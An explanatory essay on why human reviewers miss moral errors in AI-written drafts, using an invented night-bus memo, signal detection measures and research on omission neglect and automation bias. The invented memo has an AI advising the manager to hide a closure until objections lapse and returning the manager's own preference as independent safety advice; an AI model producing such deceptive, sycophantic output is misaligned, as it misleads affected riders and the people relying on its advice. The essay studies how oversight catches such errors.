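# Moral Errors in AI Outputs That Escape Human Review

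## What counts as a moral error, and what a reviewer does

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, draft advice, reports and plans on matters that affect people's lives. Organisations that use these drafts often ask a person to review them before anyone acts. The reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects each draft. Reviewers look for technical errors, such as a broken calculation, and moral errors, such as recommending deception or overlooking people whom the decision would hurt.

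Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this work a legal duty by requiring people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when there is a risk to mitigate. It includes judgments about justice and fairness among the overseer's tasks. Review is narrower than oversight because it concerns one output at a time and excludes work such as retraining a faulty system. It comes closest to what the paper calls error detection, which means identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it.

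The EU's data protection supervisor cautioned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available to the overseer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. Complaints about inattentive reviewers concern the noticing step, but moral errors can escape review before that, because the output may not contain the information that would expose them.

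### Faults by the reviewer's own standards

A moral error is a fault in a moral judgment, in its grounds, or in an action, that the reviewer would accept as a fault by their own standards if someone pointed it out. This definition allows for reviewers with different moral views. Suppose an AI memo recommends cutting a bus service because ridership fell 40%, when it actually fell 14%. One reviewer favors the greatest total benefit, and another puts the worst-off passengers first. Both would agree that the memo has a fault once they saw the records, since neither wants the decision to rest on a wrong number. Even with the figure corrected, they might disagree over whether a small gain for many riders justifies a large loss for a few. The memo could then contain a moral error by one reviewer's standards but not by the other's, without either having overlooked anything.

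Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, considered a similar standard: a moral view is mistaken if it is unstable, meaning that its holder would abandon it after changes that count as improvements, such as learning more of the facts. Egan thinks this explains much of what people mean by moral error but fails for fundamental error, where a view would survive every such improvement and still be wrong. Simon Blackburn, whose theory Egan was criticising, rejected the argument in *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009). Whoever is right, review faces the same difficulty. A reviewer who thinks that night-shift workers count for less, and would still think so after any amount of reflection, will find no fault in a memo that ignores them. By the definition above, this reviewer has missed nothing. This makes the definition usable for measuring review, since it is odd to blame someone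 for failing to catch what they would not recognise as a fault, but it also means that a perfect score is no evidence that the reviewer's values are good.

The choice of standard affects how many errors there are to count. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well people detect unfair outputs. Medicine has a milder form of the same problem. In the evaluation of *OmitEHR* (2026), a software tool that searches AI-written hospital summaries for missing information, two clinicians independently judged 250 candidate omissions from 25 summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them (56.4%) clinically meaningful. Requiring both to agree roughly halves the count, to 71 (28.4%).

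A written standard may help reviewers agree. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had pairs of AI models grade how much clinical details mattered. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.177 without written criteria and 0.662 with a rubric, but the second comparison also used different graders and items, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the rubric. A clinician with no part in the study later applied the same rubric to 12 findings and gave the same grade on 9 of them. Clinicians share training and a professional literature, while moral reviewers have less in common, so there is no reason to expect moral reviewers to agree more readily.

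### Six errors in one memo

In an invented case, a city's transport manager asks an AI system whether to close a night bus line and move the buses to daytime routes. The change would save 20,000 daytime riders 4 minutes each, but 300 night riders would lose 90 minutes each. The system argues for closure in a memo that contains six errors.

| In the memo | Kind of error | What the reviewer needs in order to see it |
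|---|---|---|
| Advice to hide the closure until the period for objections ends | Error of commission | The text alone |
| No mention of the patients whom the night riders care for | Error of omission (an omitted stakeholder) | A list of those affected |
| A comparison of total minutes and nothing else | Skewed weighing | A second weighing |
| A 40% fall in ridership, where the records show 14% | False factual premise | A source: the ridership records |
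| Safety as the reason for closure, although the advice changes once the prompt leaves out the manager's preference | Rationalization | A second run |
| A claim that experts are divided on whether shift workers use the line, although every survey agrees that they do | False balance | A source: the surveys |

An error of commission is something wrong in the output. The plainest example is the advice to hide the closure, which is the only one of the six errors that a reviewer could find from the memo alone, though a tired reviewer may still skim past it. Some AI research uses "moral error" for roughly this kind alone. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair replies by removing the morally problematic content, and tested them on toxic language, social bias and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.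 Their cases include subtle ones, such as a suggestion to donate a boat so that immigrants can go home, which contains no slur. But removing content from the bus memo would not restore the patients it leaves out.

The patients' absence is an error of omission, meaning that the output lacks something it should contain. An output can also omit a legal duty or an obvious alternative, such as running a smaller vehicle at night. An omitted stakeholder is a person or group affected by the decision whom the output never mentions. A reviewer can easily miss the patients because nothing in the text refers to them, and even a complete list of passengers would not bring them to mind, since they never board the bus. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls people in this position indirect stakeholders. It gives the example of an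 AI system that helps physicians take clinical notes, which affects patients who never use it, as well as families, insurers and hospital administrators.

Ziems and colleagues concede that listing all such people can seem intractable and that no formula decides whom to put first, but they suggest asking who is most likely to be harmed and who had little say in the design. So a missing group is not automatically an error. Closing the night line would also affect taxi drivers, who might gain customers. A reviewer may reasonably accept an output that leaves them out, but probably not one that leaves out a patient whose carer arrives an hour and a half late.

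Skewed weighing is a different failure, in which the output names the interests but gives them weights that it neither states nor defends, and that the reviewer would reject on reflection. Adding up minutes (80,000 saved against 27,000 lost) treats every minute as equally important, no matter who loses it or how many more that person loses. The memo presents this as arithmetic, with no sign that anyone could have chosen another rule. To see the choice, the reviewer has to weigh the same interests another way, for example by the largest loss to any one person, and find that the answer changes. If the reviewer does this and still prefers the total, the weighing is undefended, which is a weakness in the memo, but it is not skewed by the reviewer's own standards.

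A false factual premise is an untrue statement of fact on which a moral conclusion depends. A misspelt street name has no moral consequence, but reporting a 14% fall as 40% makes the line look nearly abandoned, and so makes closing it look nearly harmless. Because the false figure is present in the output, studies often classify this kind of error as a commission. Fox and colleagues, for example, count any fact added to a clinical note or altered in it as a commission. False premises deserve a separate name because a reviewer can't tell from the output alone that the figure is wrong, and has to check the records.

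Checking the claim that experts are divided also requires a source, but it is harder. False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or arguments for them are not equal. A writer can create it using only true sentences, for example by quoting one consultant who doubts that shift workers use the line and one planner who is sure they do. Both quotations would pass a check, so the reviewer would have to know what the surveys as a whole found. The reviewer would also have to remember that opinion really is divided on many moral and factual questions, and that presenting both sides evenly is then accurate.

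Rationalization, the most awkward of the six errors, is giving a reason that did not produce the conclusion. The memo cites safety as a reason to close a night line, but it favours closure because the manager's prompt included that preference, and the advice changes without it. The manager is therefore getting their own preference back, presented as independent advice, even though safety may be a good reason to close the line and everything the memo says about it may be true. The reviewer has to run the system again without the preference, because neither a careful reading of the memo nor the city's records will reveal the error. Since the same prompt can produce different answers, it would be prudent to run both versions several times before concluding anything.

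### Scoring a reviewer

The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer flags or corrects. Calculating it requires knowing which errors are present, so many experiments use planted errors, which the experimenters insert on purpose. The catch rate means little alone, because a reviewer who flags every item would catch every error. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags, is therefore needed too. Measuring it requires sound items for comparison, which take some thought to construct when the error is an omission. Fox and colleagues paired each clinical note that omitted a fact with an otherwise identical note that kept it.

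Psychologists combine the two rates using signal detection theory, which they first applied in studies of perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that a catch rate, which it calls the hit rate, reflects both sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones, and response bias, the general readiness to object. Factory inspectors, for example, often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they become less ready to object, not less able to spot faults. Remedies for failing eyesight or attention would then address the wrong problem. Langer and colleagues propose the same analysis for people who check AI outputs for unfairness as well as inaccuracy.

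The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, smaller proportions give negative numbers, and larger ones give positive numbers. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones at all.

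A cautious reviewer might catch 30% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound items. Since z(0.30) is about −0.52 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, this reviewer's d′ is −0.52 + 1.28, or about 0.76. A more suspicious reviewer might catch 60% of errors but wrongly flag 40% of sound items. Since z(0.60) is about 0.253 and z(0.40) is about −0.253, this reviewer's d′ is about 0.51. The second reviewer catches twice as many errors but is worse at telling errors from sound items. Subtracting the percentage wrongly flagged from the percentage caught would hide this, because the result is 20 points for both.

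Each d′ value can be converted into how often the reviewer would pick out the faulty memo when shown one sound memo and one faulty one. By Stanislaw and Todorov's formula, this rate is the proportion of the area under the standard normal curve that lies below d′ divided by the square root of 2. The cautious reviewer would choose correctly about 70% of the time and the suspicious one about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

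The suspicious reviewer is still the better choice for a city if a missed error could ruin someone's life and a false alarm wastes ten minutes. Suppose 10 of 100 memos are faulty. The cautious reviewer raises 12 objections, 3 of them justified, and misses 7 faulty memos. The suspicious reviewer raises 42 objections, 6 of them justified, and misses 4. Readiness to object is also easier to change than the ability to tell faulty memos from sound ones. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who came to understand that their disagreements were partly due to different response biases. The radiologists then learned to go through all images with a low threshold for suspicion and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

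A catch rate can be misleading without the false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues built two automated detectors for facts missing from clinical notes. One caught 24.6% of the faulty notes with 2.7% false alarms, and the other caught 36.9% with 6.2%. The two are about equally able to tell a faulty note from a sound one, since d′ works out at about 1.24 for the first and 1.20 for the second. The second has a catch rate half again as high because it flags more notes.

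The measure is independent of response bias only if the reviewer's impressions of wrongness are normally distributed for both faulty and sound outputs, with the same spread in each group. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect, and it can't be tested with yes-or-no verdicts alone. If it is false, the ranking of the two invented reviewers could change. The calculation also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, and this happens easily in studies with only a few planted errors. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, and likewise adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of sound outputs. A reviewer who finds four errors out of four then has a rate of 0.90 instead of 1.

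### A second meaning of "omission" and "commission"

Research on automation uses "omission" and "commission" differently, to describe the mistakes of the human operator. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on how people work with automated aids, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated instruction without verifying it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

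In the first of those studies, 80 students worked through simulated flights with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had watched the instruments throughout. The aid gave a wrong instruction for six other events, and students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, although they knew that the aid was fallible and the instruments were always right. Across all 100 events, the students with the aid still did somewhat better. The figures do not transfer directly to a reviewer of the bus memo, who has no similarly reliable instrument to show that a group of people is missing.

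Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, apply the terms "omission" and "commission" to the AI system instead. They define an error of omission as "not doing something that should have been done" in the system's design, development or deployment. One of their cases is a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that stopped for a reversing truck but did not sound its horn. They admit that the two classes are not fully separate, since design and implementation depend on each other.

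The two vocabularies don't always match, as the bus memo shows. If the manager never thinks of the patients because the memo doesn't mention them, the memo has an error of omission and the manager has also made one, in Skitka's sense. But if the manager approves the closure because of the 40% figure without opening the records, that is a commission error in Skitka's sense, whether the memo's own error is one of omission or commission. A finding about "omission errors" may therefore concern gaps in a text or lapses by its reader. It is safest to use "omission" and "commission" only for the output, and to call the reviewer's failure to catch either a "miss".

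## Why present errors and missing ones are noticed differently

Lawyers who draft court papers with AI have much the same problem as the manager with the bus memo. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted an AI policy with a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under the rule, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must "carefully review" it and ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". These are all errors of commission, and Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that careful review cannot deal with errors of omission. A reviewer can look up a citation in a legal database and find that the case does not exist. But if the draft leaves out a binding precedent, nothing in the draft points to it, and the reviewer can find it only by redoing the research that the AI was supposed to do. Williams concludes that, for omissions,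 reviewing the output cannot "even in principle" fulfil a lawyer's duty.

Williams reaches this conclusion by logic, since existing studies of legal AI count errors without measuring how readily people detect them. Part of the argument is that reviewers need a known total to measure what is missing. When lawyers use software to search a fixed collection of documents for those relevant to a case, they can measure what share of the relevant documents it found. A newly written draft has no such collection to check against. Moral review involves both situations. A survey could count every passenger on the night bus, but the people who depend on those passengers don't form a closed set, so no count could prove that the memo had mentioned everyone.

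### What a reviewer brings from memory

Reviewers do have to redo the work if they must certify that a draft is complete, because they must consider everything that might belong in it. Finding one particular gap can take much less work. A lawyer who has argued custody appeals for twenty years will probably notice if a brief omits the leading case. A transport manager whose father has a night carer may notice just as quickly that a draft overlooks patients who rely on such carers. Both can find the gap by comparing the draft with what they already know, without redoing the AI's work.

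Reviewers can also find some omissions from clues in the text itself. If a memo lists four options and discusses three, a reader can find the gap by counting. But a remembered list of what to check helps most with standard items, such as the leading case, and least with whatever is unusual about the decision. It also helps only if the reviewer recalls the right item at the right moment. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people deal with absences, mostly in tasks with no moral content, and their results suggest how often people recall what is missing when they need to.

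### Learning from what is not there

*Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, a study of how people judge their own perceptions, explains that the senses register what is present, but people can only infer that something is absent, by assuming that they would have detected it if it were there. People are therefore slower to report that a faint signal is absent than that it is present. A reviewer who reads the bus memo and decides that nobody is missing makes the same kind of inference, assuming that they would have thought of any missing group. The manager who never thinks of the patients gets no warning that this assumption is false.

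People also find it hard to learn a rule that depends on absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. A classroom exercise, *Concepts*, demonstrates it with pairs of three-digit numbers, such as 147 and 239. Students choose one number from each pair and learn immediately whether they were right. If the right number is always the one with a 4, the vast majority work out the rule within ten trials. If it is always the one without a 4, hardly anyone does so within 20. Both versions use the same pairs and so give students the same information, and in the second they only have to notice that the 4 is always in the wrong number.

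The exercise has no counts, but published experiments found the same asymmetry. Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported it in 1980 in *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects*. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature in Feature-Positive and Feature-Negative* (1986), McCann, Dykeman and colleagues gave adults cards on which the clue was a pair of matching letters. People solved the task in significantly fewer trials when the match marked the right answer than when its absence did. A relation between two symbols therefore produces the effect too, not only a single conspicuous symbol.

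Newman and colleagues suggested that the tendency to ignore absences might be useful because most features are absent most of the time, so a feature that does occur usually carries more information. The bus memo, for example, doesn't mention most people, and a reviewer who paid equal attention to every absence would never finish. Ignoring absences is therefore a sensible default, but it leads reviewers to miss the ones that matter.

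These experiments measure how people discover a hidden rule when they get feedback after every choice. Reviewing a single memo is a different task, so the results may be more relevant to whether reviewers improve with practice. If people can hardly learn from an absence even with corrections every few seconds, a manager is unlikely to learn from a complaint that arrives months later about a group no memo mentioned.

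In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to the reviewer's, asking 100 people to interpret bar charts of political regimes, incomes and energy sources. Each chart highlighted one case concentrated in a single category and therefore lacking categories a viewer would expect. Some participants saw this case beside several other individual cases, such as the energy production of a few countries, while the rest saw it beside an average for the whole population. Everyone first described the charts freely, then answered a prompt that directed them to what was missing.

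Participants noticed missing categories more often when they had several examples to compare than when they had an average, and they noticed far more after the prompt. By analogy, two or three earlier memos about bus closures might remind the manager of more people than a general statement of who uses public transport. The size of the prompt's effect is harder to interpret because the free description always came first, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the same chart. Asking people to find something missing may also make them more willing to report absences, including unimportant ones, without making them better at telling which ones matter.

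### Fault trees with missing branches

The bar charts showed participants the comparison, whereas a reviewer often has only memory to rely on. In the best-known test of how well memory supplies what is missing, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) used fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. They varied the structure of a tree for a car that fails to start, to see how this changed people's estimates of the causes.

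*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later paper by the same three researchers, reports the main results. In one experiment, 93 students saw a full tree with six branches: battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Both trees had a category for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category.

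Students with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the three branches missing from the shorter tree, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students with the shorter tree should have put all of these failures under "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%, but they put only 14% there.

On average, the students answered almost as if the problems on the missing branches, including starter and ignition faults, never happened. Deleting those branches from the full-tree estimates and scaling the rest up to 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for everything else. The students gave 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%. Another 26 students, who saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, did somewhat better, but still put only 22.7% of failures under "all other problems", where the full-tree estimates implied 61.1%.

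In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. This effect may matter more for moral review than the misplaced percentages. If the bus memo names only two of the five groups the closure would harm, the manager may underestimate the total harm as well as overlook the other three groups.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, so it also tests whether expertise solves the problem. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree, and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen from 6% to 44.1%, but it rose only to 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people, but the results can be read more favorably. With the same branches missing,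 the students moved about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the mechanics moved about 41%. The groups of mechanics were small, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if expertise helps.

Later research supports the kinder reading. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment (2000)* describes four more experiments on shortened fault trees. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still did not allow fully for what was missing. Williams therefore seems to be wrong in principle but not far wrong in practice. Reviewers who know the field can recover some of what a draft leaves out without redoing the work, though less than half of it on the mechanics' figures. The comparison is limited because estimating percentages is different from naming missing items. A mechanic might well have said "ignition" straight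 away if asked what the tree lacked.

The same experiments suggest that asking people to list more missing items can backfire. People who had to think of more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to think of fewer. Producing the longer list felt harder, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. People who knew little about the subject relied on how easy recall felt, while those who knew more relied on what they recalled. A manager who knows nothing about night-time care and struggles to name ten groups missing from the memo could therefore become more confident that the memo is complete.

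Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues have studied a related failure, omission neglect, in shoppers. People who read a short product description that leaves out important attributes tend to form opinions roughly as strong as if they had read a full one. Their opinions become more moderate if they know the product well, or if something reveals the omission, such as a rival product's description that includes the missing attribute. Moral reviewers might take more care than shoppers, whose mistakes harm nobody else. But shoppers are spending their own money, which should give them some incentive to notice when a camera's description omits its battery life.

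### Errors in plain sight

People do not reliably notice errors that are present. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. They did so even though they read the questions aloud and the experimenters had warned them that some questions would contain something wrong. This effect, which became known as the Moses illusion, depends on the false name resembling the true one in meaning. Hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

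These readers saw the wrong word and knew the right one, but did not compare the two. A manager who read last month that night ridership had fallen by 14% might likewise overlook the error in the memo's figure of 40%, because both figures describe a fall. A claim that ridership had doubled would be just as false but much easier to catch. The most dangerous false premises may therefore be those that are close to the truth but wrong enough to change the decision. The evidence comes from trivia questions, though, and people trying to answer a question may check its wording less carefully than people whose job is to find faults.

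A reviewer may also fail to look at available information. In the simulated-flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students with an automated aid missed far more of the unannounced events than students without one, although both groups had working instruments. The aid apparently changed where the students looked, or how often.

An AI draft could affect a moral reviewer in the same way. If the manager had written the bus memo from scratch, they might have asked who travels at night and why, and so thought of the patients. Reading a finished memo, they are more likely to consider the groups and reasons it mentions. If so, the draft weakens the list in memory that was supposed to spare the reviewer from redoing the work. The flight experiment cannot establish this. A direct test would compare people who review a memo straight away with people who first write their own list of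 those affected.

### Noticing an omission and letting it pass

A reviewer who notices an omission still has to decide whether it is serious enough to correct. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron tested it with an imaginary disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease but sometimes kills children itself. Anyone who only wanted to minimise deaths would accept a vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000, but many participants insisted on a considerably safer one.

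Spranca, Minsk and Baron studied blame in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In one of their stories, a tennis player knows his opponent has a food allergy and hopes it will make the opponent ill before their match. Many participants thought it was worse for the player to recommend the harmful dish than to say nothing while the opponent ordered it, even though the player wanted the same result in both versions.

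The bias could affect a reviewer in two ways. First, the manager might consider the memo's failure to mention the patients a minor flaw, but a false statement that no patients would suffer a serious one, even though both memos would lead to the same closure. Second, the bias could affect the manager's own choice, because rewriting the memo is an action, while approving it can feel like just letting it go ahead.

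A 1982 experiment, *The feature-positive effect in the self-perception process*, suggests another reason for leniency. In it, 52 people rated cartoons and inferred less extreme attitudes from behaviour that had not occurred than from behaviour that had. If this extends to judgments about texts, a memo that ignores the patients will seem less callous than one that mentions and dismisses them. That is a large extrapolation, since the participants were judging their own sense of humour.

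Researchers disagree about how general omission bias is. In 2003, Connolly and Reb re-examined the vaccination problem and questioned whether the evidence showed such a bias at all. Baron and Ritov defended the finding the following year. The disagreement is also moral, because many philosophers believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Reviewers who hold this view after careful thought make no error by their own standards when they treat a harmful omission more leniently than a harmful statement. Omission bias is a problem for review only when reviewers let an omission pass that they would, on reflection, want corrected.

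### Three links between an error and its correction

The experiments concern different stages of review. A simple formula separates them:

P(caught) = P(read) × P(recognized if read) × P(acted on if recognized)

To catch an error, a reviewer has to read the relevant part of the output, recognize that something is wrong with it, and then flag or correct it. If reviewers read the relevant part 80% of the time, recognize 40% of the errors there, and act on 90% of those they recognize, they catch about 29% of errors (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9).

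With these invented figures, reviewers miss about 71 of 100 errors. They never read the relevant part in 20 cases, read it without recognizing the error in 48, and recognize the error but do nothing in about 3. If they read everything, the catch rate would rise only from 29% to 36%. If they also acted on every error they recognized, it would reach 40%. Doubling recognition to 80% instead would raise the rate to 58%, even if they read no more than before. Telling reviewers to be more diligent would therefore do little good if their main problem is recognizing errors.

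The flight experiment mainly concerns reading, since the students apparently did not consult their instruments, though some may have looked at one and failed to see the problem. The Moses illusion concerns recognition alone, because people who read a question aloud have certainly read it. Fault trees, omission neglect, the bar charts and the feature-positive effect also concern recognition. The research on omission bias concerns action, and the cartoon experiment does too, though more loosely.

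A missing sentence can't be read, so for omissions "read" means reading every part of the output where the missing item could have appeared. A reviewer may find the advice to hide the closure by reading one page, but has to read the whole memo to be sure that it never mentions the patients. The reading link is therefore likely to be weaker for omissions, and to weaken further as outputs get longer.

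The formula is true by definition as long as all three rates describe the same reviewers and errors, but it can mislead if someone combines rates from different studies. Multiplying the flight students' figures by those of the people who answered the Moses question, for example, would be a mistake. The recognition rate has to come from people who read the relevant part, and they may be more careful or better informed than the rest.

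### Predicted catch rates

None of these experiments measured how often people catch moral errors. They support predictions about how the six kinds of error rank by how often reviewers miss them, but only much weaker guesses about the rates. The percentages in the table are rough estimates chosen to fit that ranking, not results from any study. They assume a reviewer with ordinary general knowledge who reads a short memo once, without sources, a checklist, or any hint that something is missing.

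| Kind of error | Predicted catch rate | Link most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | Above 50% | Reading |
| False factual premise | 20–40% if the reviewer knows the true fact; otherwise little above the false-alarm rate | Recognition |
| Skewed weighing | 15–35% | Recognition |
| False balance | 10–30% if the reviewer knows the evidence; otherwise little above the false-alarm rate | Recognition |
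| Omission, including an omitted stakeholder | Below 20% | Recognition |
| Rationalization | No higher than the false-alarm rate | Recognition |

Reviewers notice advice to deceive people most often because it conflicts with a rule that nearly all of them already have in mind. They notice false premises next most often, but some slip through because of the Moses illusion, in which people miss a wrong detail in a question even though they know the right one. Reviewers notice false balance less often than a false figure because they have to remember a body of evidence instead of one number.

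Skewed weighing falls between present and missing errors. The memo states what the night riders would lose, so the reviewer doesn't have to think of those losses, but it doesn't offer another way to compare them with the gains. Omission bias suggests that reviewers are more likely to notice when a memo plays down the harm of an action, such as closing a bus line, than when it plays down the harm of inaction, such as leaving a dangerous crossing unrepaired.

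The prediction is stricter for rationalization. If the stated reason is good, reviewers should object to rationalized memos exactly as often as to sound ones, for a d′ of 0.

Knowledge of the field and a prompt to look for what is missing should both raise the catch rate for omissions more than for errors of commission, because reviewers already catch more errors of commission and depend less on recall to do so. Some omissions should also be easier to notice than some false statements. If every memo of this kind includes a cost estimate, reviewers should notice a missing estimate more often than a false ridership figure that fits what they already believe. If experiments found that reviewers overlooked the absence of even such familiar items more often than plausible falsehoods, that would suggest that absence itself causes the difficulty, and not just the lack of an expectation.

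## Planted-error experiments on false premises and missing facts

Experimenters have planted errors in research papers, medical notes, answer keys and computer code, and counted how many the reviewers reported. None of the experiments discussed here planted a moral error, but some of the planted errors closely resemble moral errors that involve omissions or false factual premises. For example, a clinical note that omits an allergy, like the bus memo that omits the patients, leaves out something the reader needs.

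### What human reviewers find

Medical journals ran such trials long before anyone reviewed the work of language models. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports raised this number.

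Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper. Some of them then received training, but the averages for the next two papers were only 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers caught 29% to 33% of the major errors in this trial, compared with a catch rate of 25% in the earlier one. The reviewers in both trials knew the field and had the task of finding faults.

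The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Either finding it led many reviewers to recommend rejection, or reviewers who already disliked the paper searched it harder.

Physicians who check AI drafts do about as well. Fox and colleagues, who collected published figures on how well people detect omissions, cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, such as a wrong fact.

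Two other studies in the collection found higher catch rates for omissions. Clinicians who had the source document beside them caught 50.4%. Twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words that were detectable from the rest of the report, with a range of 42% to 92%. Catch rates seem to be lowest when reviewers rely on memory alone, higher when they have a source, and highest when the text itself contains a clue. But these were different people doing different tasks, and Fox and colleagues quote the figures without false-alarm rates, so some of the difference could come from how readily each group reported an error.

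In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) audited the AI drafts, so they knew of some errors in advance without planting any. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases without AI help, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. The audit found one invented detail in the drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate a catch rate, but the result fits the idea that reviewers recognize a false statement when they know the case.

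The audit also found six omissions. To judge how much they mattered, Song and colleagues checked the 36 notes the physicians had written for those cases without AI and found that 21 left out the same item. They took this as a sign that the missing items were not prominent enough to affect safety. It could also mean that physicians and AI systems overlook the same things, in which case a physician's review would offer little protection against these omissions. The audit cannot show whether this is so, because the researchers compared the omissions with the notes written without AI, not with the edited drafts.

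The physicians' edits are suggestive, though. Three other physicians, who did not know which notes had been edited, rated the edited notes as more concise than the untouched drafts but slightly less complete (4.23 out of 5, versus 4.34). The editors spent a median of 32 seconds on each note and seem to have cut more than they added. If people usually edit this way, review will remove false statements much more reliably than it fills gaps.

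### Why the physicians showed no gap

The experiments on absence led to the prediction that people miss omissions more often than false statements, but the physicians who checked messages did not. They caught objective errors at a rate within the 20% to 40% predicted earlier for false premises when the reviewer knows the true fact, but caught omissions at a rate above the predicted ceiling of 20%. Fox and colleagues conclude that human reviewers miss omissions "but not selectively", though they call the comparison indicative only.

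The study found similar rates, but it was too small to show that they are the same. If reviewers checked 40 errors of each kind and caught 30% of each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 20 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 160 errors of each kind, and more if the same few people did all the checking.

Careless reading could also hide a difference in how well physicians recognize factual errors and omissions. Suppose they properly read only 40% of the relevant passages, and recognized 80% of the factual errors and 65% of the omissions in those passages. They would then catch 32% of all the factual errors and 26% of all the omissions, both within "a quarter to a third". The 15-point difference in recognition would shrink to 6 points in the catch rate, which a small study would probably miss.

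The task may have helped with omissions too. A patient's message usually asks for something, so it roughly lists what the reply should cover, and physicians have answered many similar messages. The manager's request for advice about a night bus gives no comparable hint about the patients. The planted errors may also have differed in difficulty. Experts will agree that an omission is an error only if it is fairly obvious, but an experimenter can make a false statement as plausible as they like. Equal catch rates could then mean that easy omissions were about as hard to find as difficult falsehoods.

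*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, disagrees with Fox and colleagues and suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognize what is absent. The prediction was based on the same reasoning, so the review adds no independent measurement. On present evidence, expert reviewers of a familiar kind of document probably catch more omissions than the laboratory experiments suggest. The physicians' result is much weaker evidence about how well reviewers catch omissions when the decision is unfamiliar.

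A fair test of moral review would use the same fact for both the omission and the false premise. One version of the bus memo would leave out the patients, another would falsely state that no night rider cares for anyone, and a third would describe the patients correctly, to measure false alarms. Each reviewer would read only one version. The experimenters would then show reviewers what they had missed and ask whether they agreed that it was a fault.

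### AI reviewers and missing facts

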